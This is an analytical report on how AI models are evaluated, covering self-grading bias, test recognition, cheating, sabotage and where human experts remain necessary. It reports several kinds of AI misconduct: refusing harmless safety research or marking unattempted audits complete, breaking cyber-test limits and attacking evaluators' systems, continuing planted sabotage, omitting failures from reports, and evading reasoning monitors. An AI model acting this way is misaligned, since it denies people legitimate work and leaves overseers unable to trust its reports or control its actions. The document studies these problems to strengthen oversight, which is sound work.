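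The result doesn't answer the objection. Opus 4.7 judged the constitution test, so its bias is the relevant one, although 0.4 points is small. More importantly, the test measures only whether a label affects the score. A weaker model, different from all the graders, wrote every transcript so that graders wouldn't recognise their own work. This made the label's effect easier to isolate, but it excluded the case in which grader and target reason similarly. To measure that, Anthropic would need people or unrelated models to score the same transcripts as the Claude judges, and then check whether the Claude judges were more lenient towards models similar to themselves.

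Anthropic does guard against another kind of circularity, in which the target was trained against its evaluator. It states that, apart from the review of training records, no evaluation in the assessment uses the same tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs as the target's training.

### Outside checks

The best evidence that the result is not purely a product of Claude models testing each other comes from Petri. Meridian Labs and the UK AISI ran it on Opus 4.8 and several other models, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as investigators and Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures. Two of the three judges came from competitors, so favouritism towards Claude is unlikely to explain the whole result.

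The published scores are averages of the three judges, however, so readers can't see whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini alone would have ranked the models in the same order. Kohli found that judges from different companies also share errors. The scenarios were less realistic than those of the in-house audit. People from the two organisations read some of the transcripts, though Anthropic calls this a light inspection. They found one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour, in which Opus 4.8 followed another AI system's instructions to help undermine safety measures.

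The UK AISI also ran its own tests on an early version of Opus 4.8, using the simulated AI company that Souly and colleagues describe. The model never undermined safety research unprompted. When the institute inserted text in which the model had already begun undermining the research, it continued in 1% of cases. The institute advises caution in interpreting the results, because it covered few scenarios and the model could often tell it was being tested. Another outside tester, Andon Labs, found no clear misconduct in a simulated retail business.

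In the same tests, the UK AISI also evaluated Mythos Preview, one of the two investigators. It continued undermining the research in 7% of cases. It also partly refused 33.3% of harmless safety research tasks, compared with 14.1% for Opus 4.8, and had the worse record on both measures. An investigator that refuses some legitimate safety research may leave parts of an audit undone, although the institute didn't test Mythos Preview as an investigator.

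### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, offers evidence that a judge reading transcripts can't obtain. By screening the training transcripts, Opus 4.7 helped researchers find that in about 0.1% of episodes Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic regards this as the most concerning trend in the model's training. The finding supports in-family screening, because the older model helped reveal unwelcome behaviour in its successor. An analysis of Opus 4.8's internals then suggested that, in a small but not negligible share of episodes, it reasoned about graders without writing anything down.

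That reasoning was unwritten, so no reader of the transcripts, from any company, could have seen it. Anthropic calls the evidence preliminary, and its researchers chose what to look for inside the model. Interpretability therefore makes the assessment less dependent on Claude's judgement, but the developer is still in charge of it.

### How much people read

Anthropic says that experts spent more than a hundred hours on the assessment and read hundreds or thousands of transcripts. The company generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts. If the experts read a thousand in a hundred hours, they spent six minutes on each. At that rate, one person working full time would need about five years to read 100,000.

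People could check the main audit more thoroughly. Reading all 2,600 sessions at half an hour each would take 1,300 hours, or about a month for eight people. That is probably too slow for every release, but one person could read a random tenth of the sessions in a little over three weeks.

How people choose which transcripts to read matters as much as how many they read. Anthropic checked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by having Mythos Preview score 780 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. A researcher then read the five that scored above a low threshold. Four showed the model weighing conflicting demands in a difficult task, and one contained gibberish. None showed clear signs of sandbagging.

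The low threshold is sensible because it sends borderline cases to a person, but it leaves the other 775 to Mythos Preview's judgement. If the researcher had also read 100 of those 775 at random and found no sandbagging, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on the share of missed cases.

Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to validate AI graders against human experts and to publish the statistical uncertainty of their results.

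In-house audits can produce unflattering results. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. It cooperated somewhat more readily with misuse and with users who claimed an authority they couldn't prove. Monitoring of its use inside the company also caught rare cases in which it worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The audit result shows that the judge didn't simply favour the newest Claude, but the judge could still have overlooked a fault common to every Claude model.

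### Claude's review of the assessment

Anthropic also used Claude to check its account of the findings. It gave Mythos Preview a nearly final draft of the Opus 4.8 assessment and access to many of the company's internal chat channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos Preview found no false statements and no sign of omissions in bad faith, but it pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 behaves well in training merely to get through training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements of this would be desirable.

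Having Mythos Preview compare the draft report with Anthropic's internal messages seems a useful check on the company's candour. A model can search thousands of messages for concerns the draft left out, and few outsiders could get such access. The check is much less useful for finding faults in the model, because the messages contain only what somebody at Anthropic had already noticed. Mythos Preview had also run and scored half of the audit sessions, so it was reviewing a report on its own work.

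The trial runs for this review gave a small example of correlated judgement. Mythos Preview found its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 assessment in the chat channels and wrote a very similar one, so Anthropic had to tell it to avoid earlier reviews. Otherwise, two favourable reviews in a row would have looked like separate evidence, even though one was largely a copy of the other.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as a group and includes a review by Claude. In it, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the alignment assessment. Claude is therefore reviewing an argument that relies partly on the results of its own audits. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR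 questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk is low.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Since June 2026, Claude has also judged its own replies in ordinary use. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude writes a short assessment immediately after replying, which users don't see. The assessment notes whether the conversation involves potential harm, what kind, and whether Claude refused. Anthropic uses these assessments to decide which conversations to investigate.

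On Claude Fable 5, this system caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates don't account for conversations that both systems missed. A user who tricks Claude into believing that a request is harmless has probably also tricked it into reporting the request as harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that deliberate evasion can defeat the system.

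Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work when harm is rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, Claude would flag 780 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct. That error rate is acceptable for a first filter that doesn't block anyone.

### Rating Claude's share of the research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, so the company has to measure how much Claude contributes to that research. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had roughly reached the limits of the task-based tests. None of the employees thought it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, although some thought it might with much better supporting tools.

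In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an R&D automation index. According to the index, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

Favouritism is unlikely to explain the size of the increase, because the self-preference test found only a small bias. The evidence the raters see is a more plausible source of error. Anthropic found that earlier Claude models often left failures out when they summarised their own coding work. If the raters relied on such summaries, they would overestimate how much Claude had achieved without help. People who did the work could rate a random sample of the same tasks, which would show how far the models' ratings can be trusted.

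The index also doesn't measure speed, which the threshold concerns. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast, since 1 / (1 − 0.26) is 1.35. The actual speedup could be higher if Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower if people spend much of the saved time checking Claude's work.

In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR later estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerns an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2, but thezvi considers the two models reasonably close and argues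 that Anthropic could not confidently rule out having crossed its threshold. The estimate is too close to the threshold of 2 to settle whether Anthropic crossed it, and even a modest bias in a self-rated measure could determine which side of the threshold the company reports.

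## Models that recognise, cheat or sabotage tests

Related models can share blind spots that spoil an audit even when every model in it works honestly. A model can also spoil a test by recognising it and behaving differently from usual, by cheating, which means getting a good score in a way the rules forbid, or by sabotage, which means doing the work badly on purpose while appearing to do it well. These behaviours can occur separately. A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual, or cheat on a task that it takes to be real.

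Each behaviour causes a different problem when the model is the evaluator. Skill at recognising tests could be useful, because an auditing agent that notices a fake-looking mailbox can make it more convincing, but it can fix only what it notices. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that a setting which one generation of models takes for real may look artificial to the next. An older auditor will therefore probably overrate the realism of its tests for a newer target. An auditor that cheats might record checks it never ran. Sabotage is the most serious because a saboteur would leave out the particular faults it wanted to protect, whereas a careless auditor misses faults haphazardly and a second audit may catch them.

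### Measuring evaluation awareness

Developers' system cards usually report how often a model remarks, without prompting, that it may be in a test. A judge model scans the tested model's reasoning and output for such remarks. The rate is a lower limit, because a model can notice a test and write nothing about it. The rate also depends on what the tester can read. Souly and colleagues at the UK AISI found no such remarks from GPT-5, but had no access to its reasoning.

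Asking the model directly gives something closer to an upper limit. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions, chosen to best bring out its ability to tell the two apart, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or to score it. A transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that indicated a test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 means guesswork and 1 means perfect separation. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

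In 2025, people were better than models at telling tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues in which two human reviewers scored 0.81 on chat transcripts, while the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77. On transcripts of AI agents at work, the humans scored 0.996 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95. People may therefore still be better at judging whether a scenario looks real, though nobody has repeated the comparison on the newest models.

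Asking a model directly whether a transcript is real can mislead in two ways. Every model that Li and colleagues compared rated real conversations with Claude as more genuine than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models, so a tester who compares tests of one model with real conversations from another is partly measuring the difference between the two models. The method also relies on honest answers, and a model could hide its awareness of tests by calling every transcript real. Li and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

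Measuring a model's internal activity avoids that problem because it doesn't involve asking the model anything. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity whether the model is processing a test or a real conversation. This requires the model's weights, so for a commercial model only the developer can easily do it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's internal assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which found that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behaviour tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

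### How often recent models recognise tests

Reported rates of evaluation awareness range from almost zero to more than 80% of runs. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a judge found signs of it in fewer than 5% of runs in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The table includes higher rates from the UK AISI's simulated AI company, from *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, and from a November study in which OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of six models with similar sessions from real use.

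| Setting | Models | Runs in which the model voiced suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated AI company, with reasoning (Souly and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.3% |
| Simulated AI company, with reasoning (Souly and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 17.1% |
| Dangerous robot task, single reply (*SayDo*) | Several, pooled | 19% |
| Dangerous robot task, continuous control (*SayDo*) | Several, pooled | 6% |
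| Test of whether a coding model respects warnings (Infobae) | Six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Comparable real coding sessions (Infobae) | The same six | 4.6% to 23.5% |

The last row is a useful control because models sometimes suspect a test when they are working for a real user. How often they suspect one during a test means little without knowing how often they do so in ordinary use. Needham and colleagues likewise found that all nine models they studied guessed "test" too often.

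The rates also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 stood out in Anthropic's tests for suspecting it was being tested, but *SayDo* found no sign of this in the model's reasoning summaries. The summaries may omit such remarks, and a robot benchmark may look less like a safety test than a scenario about blackmailing an executive does.

On similar tests, newer models are usually more likely than older ones to recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within a few months. The pre-release Opus 4.5 was an exception,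 voicing suspicion about half as often as the slightly older Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether recognition changes the result

Anthropic tried to measure the effect directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content during tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then voiced suspicion much less often, and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that the mechanism was harmless, with recognising a test reminding the model of its ethical principles. Even so, the model would behave better in tests than it does with users.

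Other evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which a model's remarks about a test had little effect on its behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

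Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of the bias evaluators usually fear. Much of this gap seems to come from the models' guesses about the purpose of the test. When a model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious planted instructions, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warnings for the attack. The study matched tests with real sessions only roughly, and six models are a small sample. Even so, testers can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

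In one example from *SayDo*, an open-weight model controlling a robot suspected a simulated test and guessed wrong about what the testers wanted. It considered that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. Across the benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion could have caused this gap, or the more obviously dangerous tasks could have prompted both suspicion and caution.

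Some evaluators have concluded that they can't interpret a test when the model seems to recognise it as one. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Cheating in the UK AISI's cyber tests

In the UK AISI's cyber evaluations, a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Each task limits which systems the model may attack and what it may do there. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model in its analysis sometimes broke these limits without being prompted to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the task.

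The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports that the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model, so these rates correspond to 37 and 67 runs. The institute saw no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks each developer's training methods matter more.

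A language model monitor read the full record of each run, including any available reasoning, and labelled both the run and its individual actions. AISI's staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. If the monitor missed a fifth of the cheating runs and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6%.

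AISI's staff do the more consequential check themselves, reading transcripts for every capability result it publishes to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the score. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in those results, but it wouldn't know about cheating that its staff missed.

Asking the models was a poor substitute for either check. They often failed to acknowledge cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model admitted the action but called it permitted, possibly through honest misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A model grading its own runs would make the same judgements about what the rules allow, so it would probably pass many runs that AISI's reviewers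 would fail.

In one test, AISI's staff accidentally set up a task that no model could solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and no information leaked. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a worse case from 28 July. During a routine cyber evaluation, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that some agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In both cases, security monitoring of the surrounding computer systems detected the problem, and a judge that reads finished transcripts can't replace that monitoring.

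### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR faced this decision in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same agent software. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered the hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.

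| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The differences are large because the cheating affected the tasks that matter most for the estimate. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times, solves it honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Eight hours would then be beyond the model's horizon, at it, or well within it, respectively.

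Further analysis of the same runs can't settle which rule is right, because each rule depends on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the run assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the ones where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if it cheats when a task is hard.

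The choice also depends on what the estimate is for. A company that wants to hand long projects to GPT-5.6 Sol should care about the honest successes, so the low figure is the cautious estimate. For a safety evaluator worried about underestimating a dangerous ability, the low figure is risky, because it rests on the assumption that a model that took a shortcut could not have succeeded honestly. A person has to decide which mistake would be worse, because a model under test that made the decision would be choosing its own score.

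METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detected the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how much models cheat. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range that the tasks can measure. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

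Where evaluators can remove the shortcut, rerunning the task gives a better answer than any of the three rules. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and looked for the answer key. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that Anthropic believes this may be the first recorded case of its kind. When Anthropic later found 11 more tainted answers in one version of the test, it blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model got eight right, so marking all 11 as either wrong or correct would have misstated its ability. In another version, Anthropic just marked three such answers as incorrect. Rerunning is harder for METR because its longest tasks are expensive and the model being tested might find a new shortcut each time.

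### Whether models sabotage safety research

Sabotage tests come closest to testing a model as an evaluator, because the tasks in them resemble an evaluator's work. In the UK AISI's scenarios, an AI research assistant at a simulated AI company might summarise experiments on several versions of a model, or choose a monitor to watch real users' conversations. It could do either task badly in ways that would leave the model it is working on less safe.

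The institute's staff define each scenario by varying the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work threatens to replace the assistant, and whether the assistant works alone or with a user. Models do most of the rest. In Souly and colleagues' study of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran every scenario as the auditor, and judge models looked for sabotage. The judges flagged a few runs, but people read a sample of these and found only false alarms.

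AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger version with 297 scenarios. The institute ran it on pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None of the four sabotaged the research spontaneously, and staff again traced the few cases the judge flagged to the judge's own errors.

In a second test, the target model took over from an assistant that had already started on sabotage. A separate model wrote the record of the assistant's reasoning and actions, and the institute cut it off at various points for the target to continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user in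 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the institute doesn't know why.

This can happen outside a test when several models share a job and one inherits another's work. For example, Anthropic's auditing agents sometimes pool the findings of parallel investigations. A model that takes over a corrupted investigation should report the problem. If it continues the investigation and presents the result as sound, it fails as a check on the earlier work.

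### Models that refuse safety work

Refusal is a more visible obstacle. In the earlier study, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5 often declined safety research. They objected to reducing a model's self-preservation or its willingness to report wrongdoing, to taking part in their own training, and to making broad changes without human approval. GPT-5 showed no similar refusals. AISI's staff also met refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing the scenarios, and refused to help a researcher make test transcripts look like real use. It agreed to the second request after reading an explanation of why the research mattered, but Opus 4.5 still refused.

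A refusal can look like finished work if nobody reads the transcript. When Souly and colleagues had models run audits alone, with a tool for reporting that a task was complete, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. A program that counted completed tasks would have recorded those audits as done.

Souly and colleagues had instructed the auditor to look for misalignment, and it caused some refusals itself by turning harmless tasks into troubling ones. For example, when asked to test an assistant on improving a model's mathematics, it changed the task to teaching the model to solve students' homework instead of helping them learn. Softening the instructions reduced Sonnet 4.5's refusals but slightly increased Opus 4.5's.

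AISI found almost no refusals from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in the larger test. This is hard to reconcile with its later tests for the Opus 4.8 assessment, in which Mythos Preview partly refused a third of harmless safety tasks. The later figure may include partial refusals that the earlier one left out, or the tasks may have changed. Until AISI explains the difference, a developer shouldn't assume that its newest model will do every part of an audit.

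### How much a low sabotage rate proves

These rates could be seen as too low to matter. With no spontaneous sabotage in 297 scenarios, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at about 1%, or somewhat higher because the scenarios share elements. The continuation rates are higher, but they apply only when something else has started the sabotage. If 1% of handovers contained sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of those, it would continue sabotage in 7 of every 10,000 handovers.

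However, a model able to hide would produce the same figures. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. AISI accepts that it can't rule out such an effect.

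But a model would need to recognise almost every test to have a plausible chance of hiding sabotage. Suppose it would sabotage safety research half the time when it believed the work was real, and recognised 90% of scenarios as tests. It would then sabotage 5% of scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and the judges caught every attempt, its chance of a clean record over 297 of them would be about one in four million. If it recognised 99% of scenarios, the chance would be 23%. The clean result is therefore strong evidence against sabotage by a model that is only fairly good at recognising tests, but weak evidence against sabotage by one that almost never misses them.

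A more cautious saboteur would act only when it was sure that nobody was testing it. Souly and colleagues name this as a limitation, and no number of scenarios would expose such a model. But its caution would also restrain it in real work. Models recognise the institute's scenarios largely because the work in them is sensitive, and real safety research at an AI company is sensitive in the same way. The model would therefore do its harm in ordinary tasks that nobody thinks to simulate.

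The visible misbehaviour of current models is some evidence against the theory that they hide their aims. A model that carefully concealed its aims would have little reason to cheat openly in 14% of cyber tests or to continue a sabotage attempt in front of a judge. METR makes a similar argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating and concealment were fairly overt. METR finds this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. The argument is weaker for Opus 4.7, which never continued the sabotage. Anthropic may have trained it better, or it may have been better at recognising the test, and the 0% rate is consistent with both.

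METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection. The thezvi review of GPT-6.2 Astra's system card gives a reason to take this seriously. OpenAI found that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A model with those habits, used as an auditor, could produce a clean report on a faulty model without planning to deceive. METR thinks outsiders can't settle the matter with tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

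## Evaluation tasks that still need people

People seem the natural fallback because models can recognise tests, cheat on them and leave failures out of their reports. The case for using a person depends on whether the obstacle in each task is the model's ability or its reliability.

### Deciding what to look for

OpenAI brings in outside experts to attack its models before release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four purposes for this work: finding new kinds of risk, trying to get past safeguards, bringing in specialist knowledge and providing an independent assessment. Attacker models already do much of the attacking, but a developer's own model can't provide an independent assessment. It is less clear whether models can find risks that nobody has named yet.

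While testing spoken conversations with GPT-4o, red-teamers found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voices. A program can run that test on any number of conversations, but somebody first had to notice the problem. A judge reading transcripts would have missed it because the words were normal, and an auditing agent would have compared the voices only if someone had told it to.

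Other discoveries followed the same pattern. Red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then tested whether one model could hide a message for another to read. For the image generator DALL-E 3, people wrote the first prompts that got past the safeguards, GPT-4 expanded them into a larger set, and a GPT-4 classifier checked the results.

OpenAI chose to publish these successes, which date from a time when models were weaker. An early version of GPT-Red has since devised a class of attack that OpenAI believed was new. Models are therefore getting better at finding new ways to reach a goal that someone has set, but there is much less evidence on whether they can choose good goals.

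The closest evidence comes from AI research rather than evaluation. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents did research for 12 weeks, choosing their own hypotheses within broad themes that people had set. The agents' studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. The real gap is probably smaller, because people who find nothing new often don't write a paper, while the agents produced one study each. But the agents also tended to study small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Evaluators with the same tendency would keep testing for harms that are already known.

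CSET (2024) reached a similar view after watching GRT 2, a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON 2024 in which participants looked for flaws in a single model. No standard definition of a flaw existed, so the organisers counted any behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document that describes how the model should behave. Participants also had to show that an input was statistically likely to cause the failure. Inspect, an open-source testing tool, automated the tedious repetition this required, but participants still had to decide which failures to look for.

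The GRT 2 judges worked through the weekend and assessed every report by hand. One reason CSET gives for keeping people involved is that people often disagree about what counts as a harm. Better models would not remove that disagreement. Today's models might match the judges' verdicts quite well, but someone still has to decide the standard when the model card leaves it open. OpenAI's staff make the same kind of decision after each red-teaming campaign, when they have to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave if no existing policy covers an example. A model can draft the policy, but the company is responsible for it.

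### Writing and marking specialist tests

Biology tests still need specialists to write the questions, because someone has to know the right answers before a test can score anything. If a model wrote the answer key, related models would gain points for sharing its mistakes. Specialists are needed even when models outperform them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, even in their own specialities.

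Chemistry has the same problem, since a synthesis route can look plausible on paper and fail at a step that only an experienced chemist would question. Mental-health conversations are even harder to evaluate because no experiment can show which reply is right. A reassuring reply may suit one user and endanger another who is hinting at suicide, and testers can't ethically expose people in crisis to a risky model to see what happens. Clinicians' judgement is the best standard available, though they will sometimes disagree.

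Specialists can put some of their knowledge into a rubric for a model to apply. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), two outside experts in influenza research worked with staff from the contractor Nemesys Insights on a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3. The rubric listed 14 elements that a plan would need to succeed in a laboratory. A judge model could check a plan against such a list, but it would probably not detect a missing element. The specialists might also have missed one, because nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges this and adds that the results were not statistically significant.

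In a recent laboratory trial, participants tried to assemble pieces of DNA with advice from the best models of mid-2025 instead of a specialist. The models frequently suggested wrong sequences and reagents. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the transcripts, also found that the advice was often incorrect. If an evaluator had asked another mid-2025 model to grade this advice, it would probably have passed much of it, because models often share mistakes.

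Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. A 2026 model could therefore probably grade the 2025 advice quite well, but evaluators mostly need to grade the newest models, and no better judge exists for those. Sometimes a physical test can replace both the judge and the specialist. In the trial, a laboratory sequenced the participants' DNA and staff checked that it matched the target, so nobody had to judge whether the work looked right.

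### Trials in which people are the subject

Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

The trial had 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on laboratory tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had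 to work out which materials they needed. The staff who measured the results didn't know which group a sample came from, but participants inevitably knew which group they were in.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with internet access but no models (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 40.4% of the model group and 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

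The likelihood ratio used earlier for clean test results shows that this result rules out little. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that models had no effect and that they doubled the odds of success. The trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and it would find no significant difference at least 95% of the time if there were no effect. Finding no significant difference should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the probability falls from 50% to about 22%.

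Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the model group got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

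No model can replace the participants, because the trial measures what people do with a model's help. A simulated novice would have to ask bad questions, believe wrong answers and mishandle cells about as often as real novices do. It would also have to leave useful features unused, since 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image to them.

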